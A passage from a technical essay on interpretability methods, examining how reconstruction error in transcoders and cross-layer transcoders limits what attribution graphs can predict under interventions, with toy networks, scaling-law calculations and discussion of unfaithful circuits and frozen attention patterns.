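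The team hoped to test cross-layer superposition directly with a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features read from and write to many layers at once, but gave up because too many of its features never activated. They also trained simple classifiers to read facts about a sentence from its error vectors. At first these seemed more accurate than classifiers trained on the whole residual stream, which would have been surprising because the residual stream includes the error. The advantage disappeared once the team trained the classifiers with a better method.

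### The cost of halving the error

Zhuo and colleagues measured how the error of a CLT falls as its dictionary grows. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, holding the number of active features constant, and found that

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained and $m$ is the number of features per layer. Doubling the dictionary lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. Halving it takes $2^{1/0.16}$, or about 76, times as many features.

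For their best CLT, that would mean increasing the total number of features from 1.2 million to 90 million to reduce the unexplained share from 27% to 13.5%. Anthropic's largest CLT has 30 million features, so 90 million is not unreasonable. The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. The CLT with 1.2 million features already has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it explains. The larger one would have about 7 trillion.

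Even halving the unexplained variance would shorten the typical error vector by only 29%, because unexplained variance is a squared length. An error node's edges are proportional to the vector's length if its direction stays the same. Halving those edges would therefore require reducing the unexplained variance to a quarter, which by the same formula would take about 5,800 times as many features.

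Doubling the number of active features helps even less than doubling the dictionary size. The unexplained variance fell as $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer, so halving it would take about 200 times as many active features, or some 75,000 on every token. If the two effects multiply, which Zhuo and colleagues did not test, halving it would take a dictionary about 11 times as large and about 11 times as many active features.

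All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since both power laws come from a fourfold range. They also assume that the error can fall to zero. For SAEs, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got the best fit from a power law plus a constant, as Engels and colleagues report, and the constant is a floor that no dictionary size gets below. A fourfold range is too narrow to rule out such a floor. Suppose that the unexplained variance could never fall below 15%. The table compares this with the pure power law, choosing the curves to agree at both ends of the measured range:

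| Features per layer | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 16,384 | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| 32,768 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 2.5 million | 13.5% | 18.0% |

The two curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in the middle of the range, which would be hard to detect. But under one curve, the error can be halved by using 76 times as many features, while under the other it can't be halved by adding features.

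A better training method can improve reconstruction without a larger dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU at the same dictionary size, and by their scaling law the gain is equivalent to making the dictionary about three times larger. This is probably partly because 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped firing, compared with 3% of the Cross-Layer TopK features. Cross-Layer TopK did better than a fixed budget per layer in the first 27 of the 36 layers, but worse in the last nine.

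### Falling error without new features

The error can shrink steadily without the dictionary steadily capturing more of what it had missed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows why. It treats training an SAE as dividing $N$ dictionary entries among the true features to minimize the total loss.

If every true feature is a single direction, each needs one dictionary entry, and a dictionary with $N$ entries has the lowest loss when it covers the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and every added entry captures a new feature.

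Curved features, or feature manifolds, can absorb many entries each. Suppose that the loss on a feature with $n$ entries falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$, while the number of features discovered grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

As a dictionary grows, more and more of the new entries cover common curved features in finer detail instead of capturing rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

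Qwen3-8B's exponent of 0.16 could come from either regime. Perhaps $\alpha$ is 0.16 and the dictionary finds new features as fast as it grows. Or perhaps $\beta$ is 0.16 and $\alpha$ is, say, 0.5, in which case 76 times as many entries would find only about 28 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues don't know which regime real SAEs are in. When they trained SAEs on artificial curves whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after relatively few entries, so the second regime may not arise in practice.

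### Corrections or only more parameters

McMullin gives credit to corrections that come from the model, and some improvements to dictionaries come close to this standard. If a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, researchers can roughly predict which concept a larger dictionary will add before they train it, without fitting the error on any particular prompt. The new features can also be shown to be wrong, because people can check what they respond to.

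Dictionaries that span layers might also reduce the errors. The theory of cross-layer superposition implies that they should reconstruct activations more efficiently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a crosscoder in an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than separate SAEs for each layer with the same total number of features. But this result has a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries many features unchanged from layer to layer, so separate SAEs waste entries by learning the same feature repeatedly. A crosscoder would therefore have an advantage even if no feature took several layers to compute.

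The evidence on size alone is less encouraging. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, always with 64 active features, and repeated the training from different random starting points. They counted the features that had a close match in another run:

| Dictionary size | Features with a match | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
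| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The dictionary grew about 32-fold, but the number of features that recurred in another run only a little more than doubled. Most of the recurring features closely matched individual neurons of the original model. If the other features were parts of the model that the smaller dictionary had left out, separate runs should find many of the same ones, unless the model has so many rare features that each run finds a different selection. These features aren't meaningless, since transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out. But which of them a run learns seems to depend heavily on its random start.

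A related theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can activate different features for the same input while both stay within the allowed number of features and the same limit on reconstruction error, so a low error isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Features can be wrong even when the error is very low. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs in an artificial setting where the true features are known. The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE, and its features were closer to the true ones. This suggests that evidence from SAEs may make transcoders look worse than they are. Still, the average cosine similarity between the transcoder's output vectors and the true ones was only 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

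Researchers thus know how to reduce the error, so this part of the Galilean pattern holds. Adding a feature for a rare concept can also meet McMullin's stronger test, that the correction come from the model itself, if the concept appears at the predicted dictionary size and recurs in separate training runs. If a retrained dictionary lowers the error but its new features differ from run to run, the lower error shows only that more parameters fit the data better.

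## Why the error terms are exact on one prompt and can fail under intervention

An explanation should let people predict what would happen if something changed. From the Michael Jordan graph, a reader would predict that suppressing the Michael Jordan features makes "basketball" a less likely answer. But the graph also includes error nodes, whose values come from a run without the intervention. The prediction is therefore reliable only if the errors stay the same under the intervention, as the third condition for a controlled idealization requires.

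### What the exact match is worth

The local replacement model matches the original on the traced prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence for the graph, though researchers sometimes treat it as such. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares the original model's predictions with those of its approximation on ten samples. The mean KL divergence was 46.96 without error nodes and 0.0014 with them. The paper presents this 99.997% fall as validation of its graphs' design, but almost any transcoder would have produced it. The divergence without error nodes is more informative, because it shows that the features alone gave predictions very far from the model's on those samples.

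*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. To be faithful, the attribution must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. By this standard, the exact match establishes faithfulness only for the case with no intervention.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model. The explanation applies to the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it, and matching outputs can't show that it is.

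### Two networks with the same graph

Two invented networks show how this can go wrong. Each has an input $u$, one MLP block, and a logit equal to twice the block's output. In the first network, the block outputs $1.2u$. In the second, it outputs $u + 1$, where the 1 comes from elsewhere in the prompt and does not depend on $u$. Both networks have the same transcoder, which has a single feature with activation $u$ and reconstructs the block's output as $u$.

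On a prompt where $u = 5$, both blocks output 6. The reconstruction is 5, the error is 1 and the logit is 12. The two attribution graphs are identical, with an edge of 10 from the feature to the logit and an edge of 2 from the error node. Both have a replacement score of 0.83.

If $u$ changes, the graph's prediction is $2u + 2$, because the error stays at 1:

| Value of $u$ | Logit predicted from the graph | First network | Second network |
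|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (traced prompt) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 22 | 24 | 22 |

The prediction is always right for the second network, but for the first it is right only on the traced prompt. In the first network the error is a fifth of $u$, so it should have gone to zero when $u$ did. Holding the error constant is correct only for the second network, because it treats the error like a structural disturbance in economics, which doesn't change when we intervene on $u$.

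The size of the error does not affect this diagnosis. If the second block's output were $u + 20$, the error node would supply most of the logit and the replacement score would be poor, but the graph would still correctly predict the effect of every change in $u$. The replacement score measures how much of the output the features leave unexplained. To predict an intervention, a researcher also needs to know whether the unexplained part depends on what the intervention changes.

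### How fast the error changes

The same reasoning applies to a real MLP block. Write $f(x)$ for its output, $\hat{f}(x)$ for the transcoder's reconstruction and $e(x) = f(x) - \hat{f}(x)$ for the error. Suppose an intervention changes the block's input from $x$ to $x'$. The original model then computes $\hat{f}(x') + e(x')$, while the local replacement model computes $\hat{f}(x') + e(x)$, with the old error. For a later feature or logit that reads the block's output with linear weights $w$, the prediction misses by

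$$w \cdot \left(e(x') - e(x)\right)$$

or the weight times the change in the error. If the error never changes by more than $K$ for each unit of change in the input, the miss is at most

$$\lVert w \rVert \, K \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

In the first toy network, $w$ is 2 and $K$ is 0.2. Setting $u$ to 0 changes it by 5, so the bound is 2, which equals the prediction error. In the second network, $K$ is 0 and the graph's predictions are exact.

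Controlling the idealization would require a value for $K$, which the method doesn't supply. Adding the error back only makes the values match at one point, despite the comparison Ameisen and colleagues draw with a Taylor approximation. Training never directly compares how the transcoder and the block respond to a small change.

For the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, no single $K$ covers every case. A JumpReLU feature switches off abruptly when its input falls below the threshold, so the reconstruction jumps. The MLP block's output changes smoothly, so the error must jump by the same amount in the opposite direction. A usable bound would need an extra term for every feature that an intervention might switch on or off.

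Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, derives a true Taylor bound for a different kind of graph. Its nodes are the features of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers, and its edges are derivatives of the original model, so the slopes match as well as the values. If those derivatives change by at most $L$ per unit of distance during the intervention, then the predicted input to a later feature with encoder vector $w$ is wrong by at most

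$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert w \rVert \, L \, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the change that the intervention makes. Halving the intervention divides this bound by four, whereas the bound for a frozen error only halves.

Even here the control is partly empirical, because Li estimates $L$ from three points and can't guarantee that it holds between them. On positions held out from calibration, the estimated bound was tight enough to settle 59% to 87% of the predictions about which features would be active, and all of those were correct. The bound covers the features' inputs but not the model's final output.

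### Errors that respond to interventions

The lack of a bound matters because the evidence suggests that real errors often don't stay constant like the 1 in the second toy network. Engels and colleagues could predict much of an autoencoder's error from the activation it was reconstructing, and found that the outputs of earlier autoencoders explain part of the error. An error that depends on earlier features will usually change when someone suppresses those features.

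Li's experiments show this more directly. They use autoencoders with a TopK rule, which in Pythia-70M keeps the 16 highest-scoring features at each token. The standard graph assumes the same features stay active after an intervention. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new scores and selects the top 16 again. On one pair, it reduced the median error in the predicted feature changes from 74% of the true change to 12%.

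Li then tested whether better predictions of the features also gave better predictions of the model's behaviour, using the choice between singular and plural verbs. The test put the predicted features into the model at layer 4 and kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, just as the local replacement model does. Over 4,893 interventions, the average mistakes in the predicted preference for the correct verb were as follows:

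| Prediction | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

More accurate features gave a worse prediction because the error was frozen. When a feature drops out of the top 16, the autoencoder stops representing it, but the model's own activation may have barely changed. The part of the activation that the feature represented moves into the error. At the median, the features that entered or left would alone have changed the activation 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as it actually changed, and in the model a change in the error cancels the excess. The margin graph predicts these entries and exits correctly but keeps the old error, so it predicts too large a change. The standard graph leaves out both the entries and exits and the compensating change in the error, and the two omissions partly offset each other.

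These mistakes also accumulate over several steps. Li predicted how an intervention would change features two layers later, using the predicted features of the layer between. On a scale where predicting no change scores 1, the standard graph's error was 0.884 and the margin graph's was 0.999. A calculation that followed the whole activation, including the part outside the features, had an error of 0.053. The chain of features missed most of the effect because it left out the change in the middle layer's error term.

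The abrupt TopK rule probably makes Li's results worse. With ReLU autoencoders, whose features fade out gradually, the features that entered or left accounted for a change only 4.5% as large as the change in the activation. Attribution graphs use transcoders, and JumpReLU transcoders should fall somewhere between TopK and ReLU autoencoders. Their features jump at the threshold, but the number of active features isn't fixed, so one feature's rise need not turn another off.

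### Error nodes with inputs

An error node can also have causes in the graph. In the autoencoder circuits of Marks and colleagues, the error is a function of the activation, and the method draws edges into error nodes as well as out of them. To estimate an edge into an error node, the method multiplies how strongly the error responds to an earlier node by how strongly the output responds to the error.

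This would distinguish the two toy networks. In the first, the error changes by 0.2 for each unit of $u$, so lowering $u$ by 5 lowers the error by 1 and the logit by a further 2. The corrected prediction is 0, as it should be. In the second network, the edge from $u$ to the error is zero, and the prediction stays at 2.

Marks and colleagues found a way to do the calculation in one backward pass through the model. The obvious method needs a separate pass for each entry of the error vector, which has as many entries as the activation. For transcoders, the bigger problem is that the graph would lose its linearity. The missing part of an MLP block's output comes from the block's own neurons, so tracing it back means going through the nonlinearity that the transcoder was meant to bypass. Edges into the error would then be approximations that hold for small changes, while the existing edges between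 features are exact once attention and normalization are frozen.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could trace attributions back from error nodes. They note that this would leave an uninterpretable hole in the graph, but might still give more insight than error nodes without inputs. It would at least show which features the errors depend on, and so which interventions make the frozen errors unreliable.

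### What suppression experiments can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model, with a procedure they call constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the undisturbed run, change one feature's contribution to them over a range of layers, and hold the results fixed. The MLP blocks after that range respond normally, but attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

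The procedure changes only the feature's contribution, so the error term keeps its original value. In the first toy network, removing the feature would subtract 5 from the block's output of 6 and leave 1. The logit would be 2, as the graph predicts, even though the network's real logit is 0 when $u$ is 0. The experiment would match the graph's predictions for both networks, so it could not show that the graph is wrong about one of them.

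Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and write that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". This is because an edge is the feature's contribution multiplied by fixed linear weights, and the experiment removes that contribution and passes the difference through the same weights. The real test is whether the graph predicts knock-on effects. Suppose feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but C falls only if the model's own MLP blocks respond to the change in B as the graph implies.

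Over 20 prompts, influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers removed each feature across three layers, starting at its own, and recorded how much every later feature changed. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. But the comparison includes direct effects as well as knock-on effects, so some of the agreement comes from how the graph is constructed. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the effects, so it would be the same if every effect were half as large as the graph implied.

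Another difficulty is that setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its original value. Even that can be too weak. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A feature for giving an acronym with "A" in a certain position had only a minor effect at −1 times its original value, and the researchers had to go to −5 times to see a clear one. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of the mechanisms, because several features often share a role and a patch covers only some layers.

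A frozen error would have the same result. In the first toy network, setting the feature to −0.2 times its value makes its contribution −1, which cancels the leftover error of 1 and gives the correct logit of 0. Similarly, a factor of −5 could mean that the error contains five times as much of the concept as the feature does. It could equally mean that other features contain the concept, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the factor alone.

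Negative activations also never occur in normal operation, because JumpReLU features are either zero or positive. Setting a feature to a negative value may push the model into states it never reached in training. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* excludes such tests, because it requires interventions to produce states that training has prepared the model for.

### Perturbing the whole replacement model

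Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way at a single token and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. They pushed the residual stream in a random direction, pushed it in the direction to which a feature is most sensitive, or changed an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic disturbance. Features that were inactive on the original prompt could become active, and attention stayed frozen in both models.

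One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, so the difference between the two changes was roughly 63% as long as the true change. Even a perfectly scaled prediction would have a squared error of 0.36 at a cosine similarity of 0.8, so one layer on, the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right and most of the error is in its direction.

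Agreement gets much worse over later layers. The predicted direction of the disturbance gradually becomes less accurate, while its predicted size can be catastrophically wrong. Frozen errors are probably not the only cause. The original model rescales its residual stream before each block, which can dampen a disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps the old scaling factors. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the error in size. The test therefore measures the combined effect of several simplifications and can't isolate the effect of the error nodes.

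Larger dictionaries did slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size. More features made the errors smaller on undisturbed text, but did not make the replacement model respond more like the original. This is awkward for the Galilean picture, in which researchers improve an idealization by shrinking its residue. Per-layer transcoders were broadly similar to cross-layer ones in direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then built up slightly faster than in cross-layer ones.

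The third condition therefore holds only approximately and over short distances. A graph predicts reasonably well what an intervention will do a layer or so later. For effects many layers away, which include most effects on the output, the graph's frozen values predict size poorly and direction less reliably as the distance grows.

### Coarse successes and later tests

Ameisen and colleagues recognize that these results seem to conflict with their case studies, where interventions mostly had the expected effects. They say the case studies tested much coarser claims. In those studies, they usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether other groups and the output moved in the right direction, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and have substantial room to improve.

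In one of their arithmetic examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and the graph contains separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the two pathways would suggest, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By analogy, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but the pattern from the first experiment did not predict the new digit in the second.

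Hanna and Ameisen ran a stronger test of knock-on effects on Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans ahead to "accountant" should choose "an" over "a". The graphs contained features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where they had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. When they froze all other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much weaker effects, and multiplying the planned-word features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passed through other features, and the experimental method does not automatically confirm that part of the graph.

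The results were less convincing elsewhere. Interventions had almost no effect on prompts where the right word was "a". In a separate experiment, steering with the planning features often made the models produce the planned word but seldom the article. These tests also checked only the coarse claim that probabilities moved in the expected direction.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* varies the prompt instead of the features. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire found features that looked relevant, but some behaved differently when the starting year changed. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured high numbers almost regardless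 of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The graph for 1711 therefore identified features that help with 1711, not the model's general method of comparing years.

Even a test of knock-on effects has to be run in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, explains that the effects of a perturbation inside the local replacement model match the graph by definition, because the graph describes that model. It therefore removes single features from FLUX.1 itself and compares the effects on other features with the graph's predictions.

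Researchers could also measure how the errors change. After changing something early in the original model, they would pass each later block's new input through both the block and its transcoder, subtract the transcoder's output from the block's, and compare the difference with the frozen error. In the first toy network, the new error would be 0, while the frozen error in the graph is 1. Such measurements could provide corrections like Francis Baily's for pendulums swinging in air, with the same limitation that they would be reliable only for interventions similar to those already tested.

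## Distortions that leave no error node

The fourth condition for a controlled idealization is that the record covers everything the replacement model leaves out. Error nodes record only what the transcoders fail to reconstruct on one prompt, so they miss several omissions. A transcoder can reach the right output by a different computation from the original model's. The graph also omits how the model set its attention patterns and normalization factors, and which features it kept inactive. People also make mistakes when they name the features. Any of these can mislead a reader even if every error node is zero.

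### Different mechanisms with the same output

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's, and could then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to inspect completely.

The original model in this example is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons per number:

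$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

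$\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. The original model does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

The sparsity penalty causes this, because processing $p$ the way the original does takes three active features, while the memorizing feature handles $p$ alone. Olah found that whether such features appeared depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

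Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1, $b$ is 2 and no other feature fires near $p$. The feature then has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and writes exactly the right output, so the error is zero. The graph would show three inputs feeding one feature, which feeds three outputs. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second input. If the second input drops to 0.9, the original outputs (1, 0.9, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

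The two functions agree in value at $p$ but not in slope. The slopes form a table called the Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. Olah added the mismatch between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing this mismatch in full would take a great deal of compute, but comparing how the two functions respond to small random changes gives an estimate with much less. The new term removed the memorizing feature, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly off. Researchers could also add the mismatch to the record, reporting it for each layer and token next to the error vector.

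A slope comparison would need careful interpretation. A transcoder can imitate the right slopes with features that have large weights but barely fire. Some mismatch may also be harmless. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the block has many small sensitivities that a good transcoder need not copy. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians for real transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. In the late layers, the MLP block's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that closely resemble a single neuron, and the other features matched worse. Neuron-like features account for over half of all activations in late layers but hardly any in early ones. The worse match doesn't prove that the other features are wrong, because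 if Olah is right about superposition, a correct feature that combines several neurons should also match less well.

*Sparse Transformer* avoids this ambiguity because its language model has known units. The MLP block had 8,192 neurons and used eight at a time, and the transcoder had the same number of features and the same limit. An exact copy was therefore possible, but the transcoder's output vectors were still about 45 degrees off on average.

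### Multi-step circuits rewritten as single steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step of the computation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a two-layer network that they built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

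$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and likewise for $c$ and $d$ with $g$ and $h$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

so $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four cancelled values that should be zero. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they recovered the second step.

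When the input is $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. In the CLT's graph, the answer comes directly from a first-layer feature, nothing takes $e$ or $g$ as input, and every error node is zero. According to the graph, setting $e$ to zero would therefore leave the answer at 1, but in the real network $i$ would become ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Checking the reconstruction cannot reveal this mistake, but an experiment that cuts the connection between the two layers can.

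Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine features that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 9. Once the penalty's tanh function levels off, the penalty for the single feature is about a ninth of the total for the nine. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so extra output vectors add no penalty. Training therefore favours early features that write the results of later steps in advance.

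In real language models nobody knows the true circuit, so the evidence is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders their contribution built up steadily with depth.

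Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version in Qwen3-8B and refer to the same incentive. Their CLT used the most features per token in the middle of the model (14.4 in layer 16). Layer 3 used nearly as many (13.8), although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer averaged only 0.9. Features from earlier layers produced part of what the last layers would otherwise have had to compute.

The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence, in which "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" leads to "sell". With per-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues found features that promote any form of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead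 of "sell". The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features, and in it the answer came mostly from early features for individual tokens.

In the first graph, the model combines general grammar with some memorized details, whereas in the second it looks up the text. The suppression experiment supports the first explanation over the second, because it changed the original model's output and worked similarly on an invented licence. But Lange and colleagues accept that the model may really use a lookup here, and that the steps in between may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

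Ameisen and colleagues report a similar discrepancy for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. A CLT is partly meant to merge chains of identical features, such as the repeated Copenhagen features, which can arise because the residual stream grows with depth in many models and a model has to keep amplifying information it still needs. But an exchange between two different concepts is a computation, and if the original model performs it, the CLT graph misdescribes that model. Researchers could test this by suppressing the Denmark features in one middle layer of the original model and checking whether the Copenhagen features in later layers weaken.

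A number reported with the CLT graph would not reveal a skipped step, because a shortcut past nine layers looks the same as a feature that the model really maintains for nine layers. The practical way to report skipped steps is to make a second graph with per-layer transcoders and mark where the two graphs disagree. Lange and colleagues also suggest penalizing each layer's output vector separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. A commenter on their work who had tried something close to the separate penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

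### Whether broad data and layer-by-layer matching help

Ameisen and colleagues hope that two aspects of training limit these problems. They train on a broad range of text, and the CLT has to reproduce the output of every layer instead of only the final answer. Olah supports the second point with a comparison to sorting. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but two whose memory matches after every step are probably the same algorithm.

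This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders. Each one receives the real input of its block and produces the output in a single nonlinear step. It can misrepresent what happens inside the block, as in the absolute-value model, but it can't skip the block.

The argument is much weaker for CLTs. The CLT in the Boolean network matched both layers on every possible input, so neither more data nor stricter matching could have corrected it. It worked out both states at the start and wrote each one to the right layer, without having to compute the second from the first as a sorting algorithm would.

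More text can't solve this in general, because a network's inputs determine its intermediate values, so no ordinary input changes $e$ without changing $a$ or $b$. Only an intervention can distinguish an answer that depends on $e$ from one that depends directly on $a$ and $b$.

The size of real models probably helps more. A lookup table for 16 inputs needs only a few features, but one for all the contexts a language model encounters would be impossibly large. An early feature also can't use information that attention brings to its position only in a later layer. Skipped steps should therefore be most common in short computations at a single token, and in text common enough to justify its own feature. Licences and famous capitals fit that description. Removing repeated passages from the training data should also reduce the number of memorizing features like Olah's, but changing the data doesn't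 affect the parts of the model that the method freezes.

### Frozen attention patterns

Freezing attention predates attribution graphs. Dunefsky and colleagues held attention scores fixed in their transcoder circuits, so they couldn't explain how features affect where a head attends. They argued that what a head copies is informative enough by itself. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where it isn't, and call their graphs for those prompts "essentially useless".

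One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which show that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the text, but not why it attended to that word. Earlier research on tiny models explained this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the current word last time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

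Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but leaves out how the model selected 1945 as the correct option.

Attribution graphs don't show how attention patterns are formed, and this omission produces no error nodes because the local replacement model copies the patterns exactly from the original model. A graph could therefore have a perfect replacement score and still miss the most important part of the computation. Experiments that suppress a feature usually miss it too, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. Researchers would have to repeat them while letting the patterns change. If suppressing a feature changes the answer only in the repeated experiment, the feature affects the answer by changing which tokens the model attends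 to.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to put this information back. Before a head's scores become an attention pattern, the score between the position that looks, $q$, and the position it looks at, $k$, is a product of the two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features with activations $a$ and directions $d$, the score splits into pairs:

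$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Kamath and colleagues use a head's own matrix, $W_{QK}$, to split its attention score into terms for pairs of features. Each term measures how much a feature at one position and a feature at another together raised or lowered the score. Reconstruction errors have their own terms, so any part of the score that the features miss is visible. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

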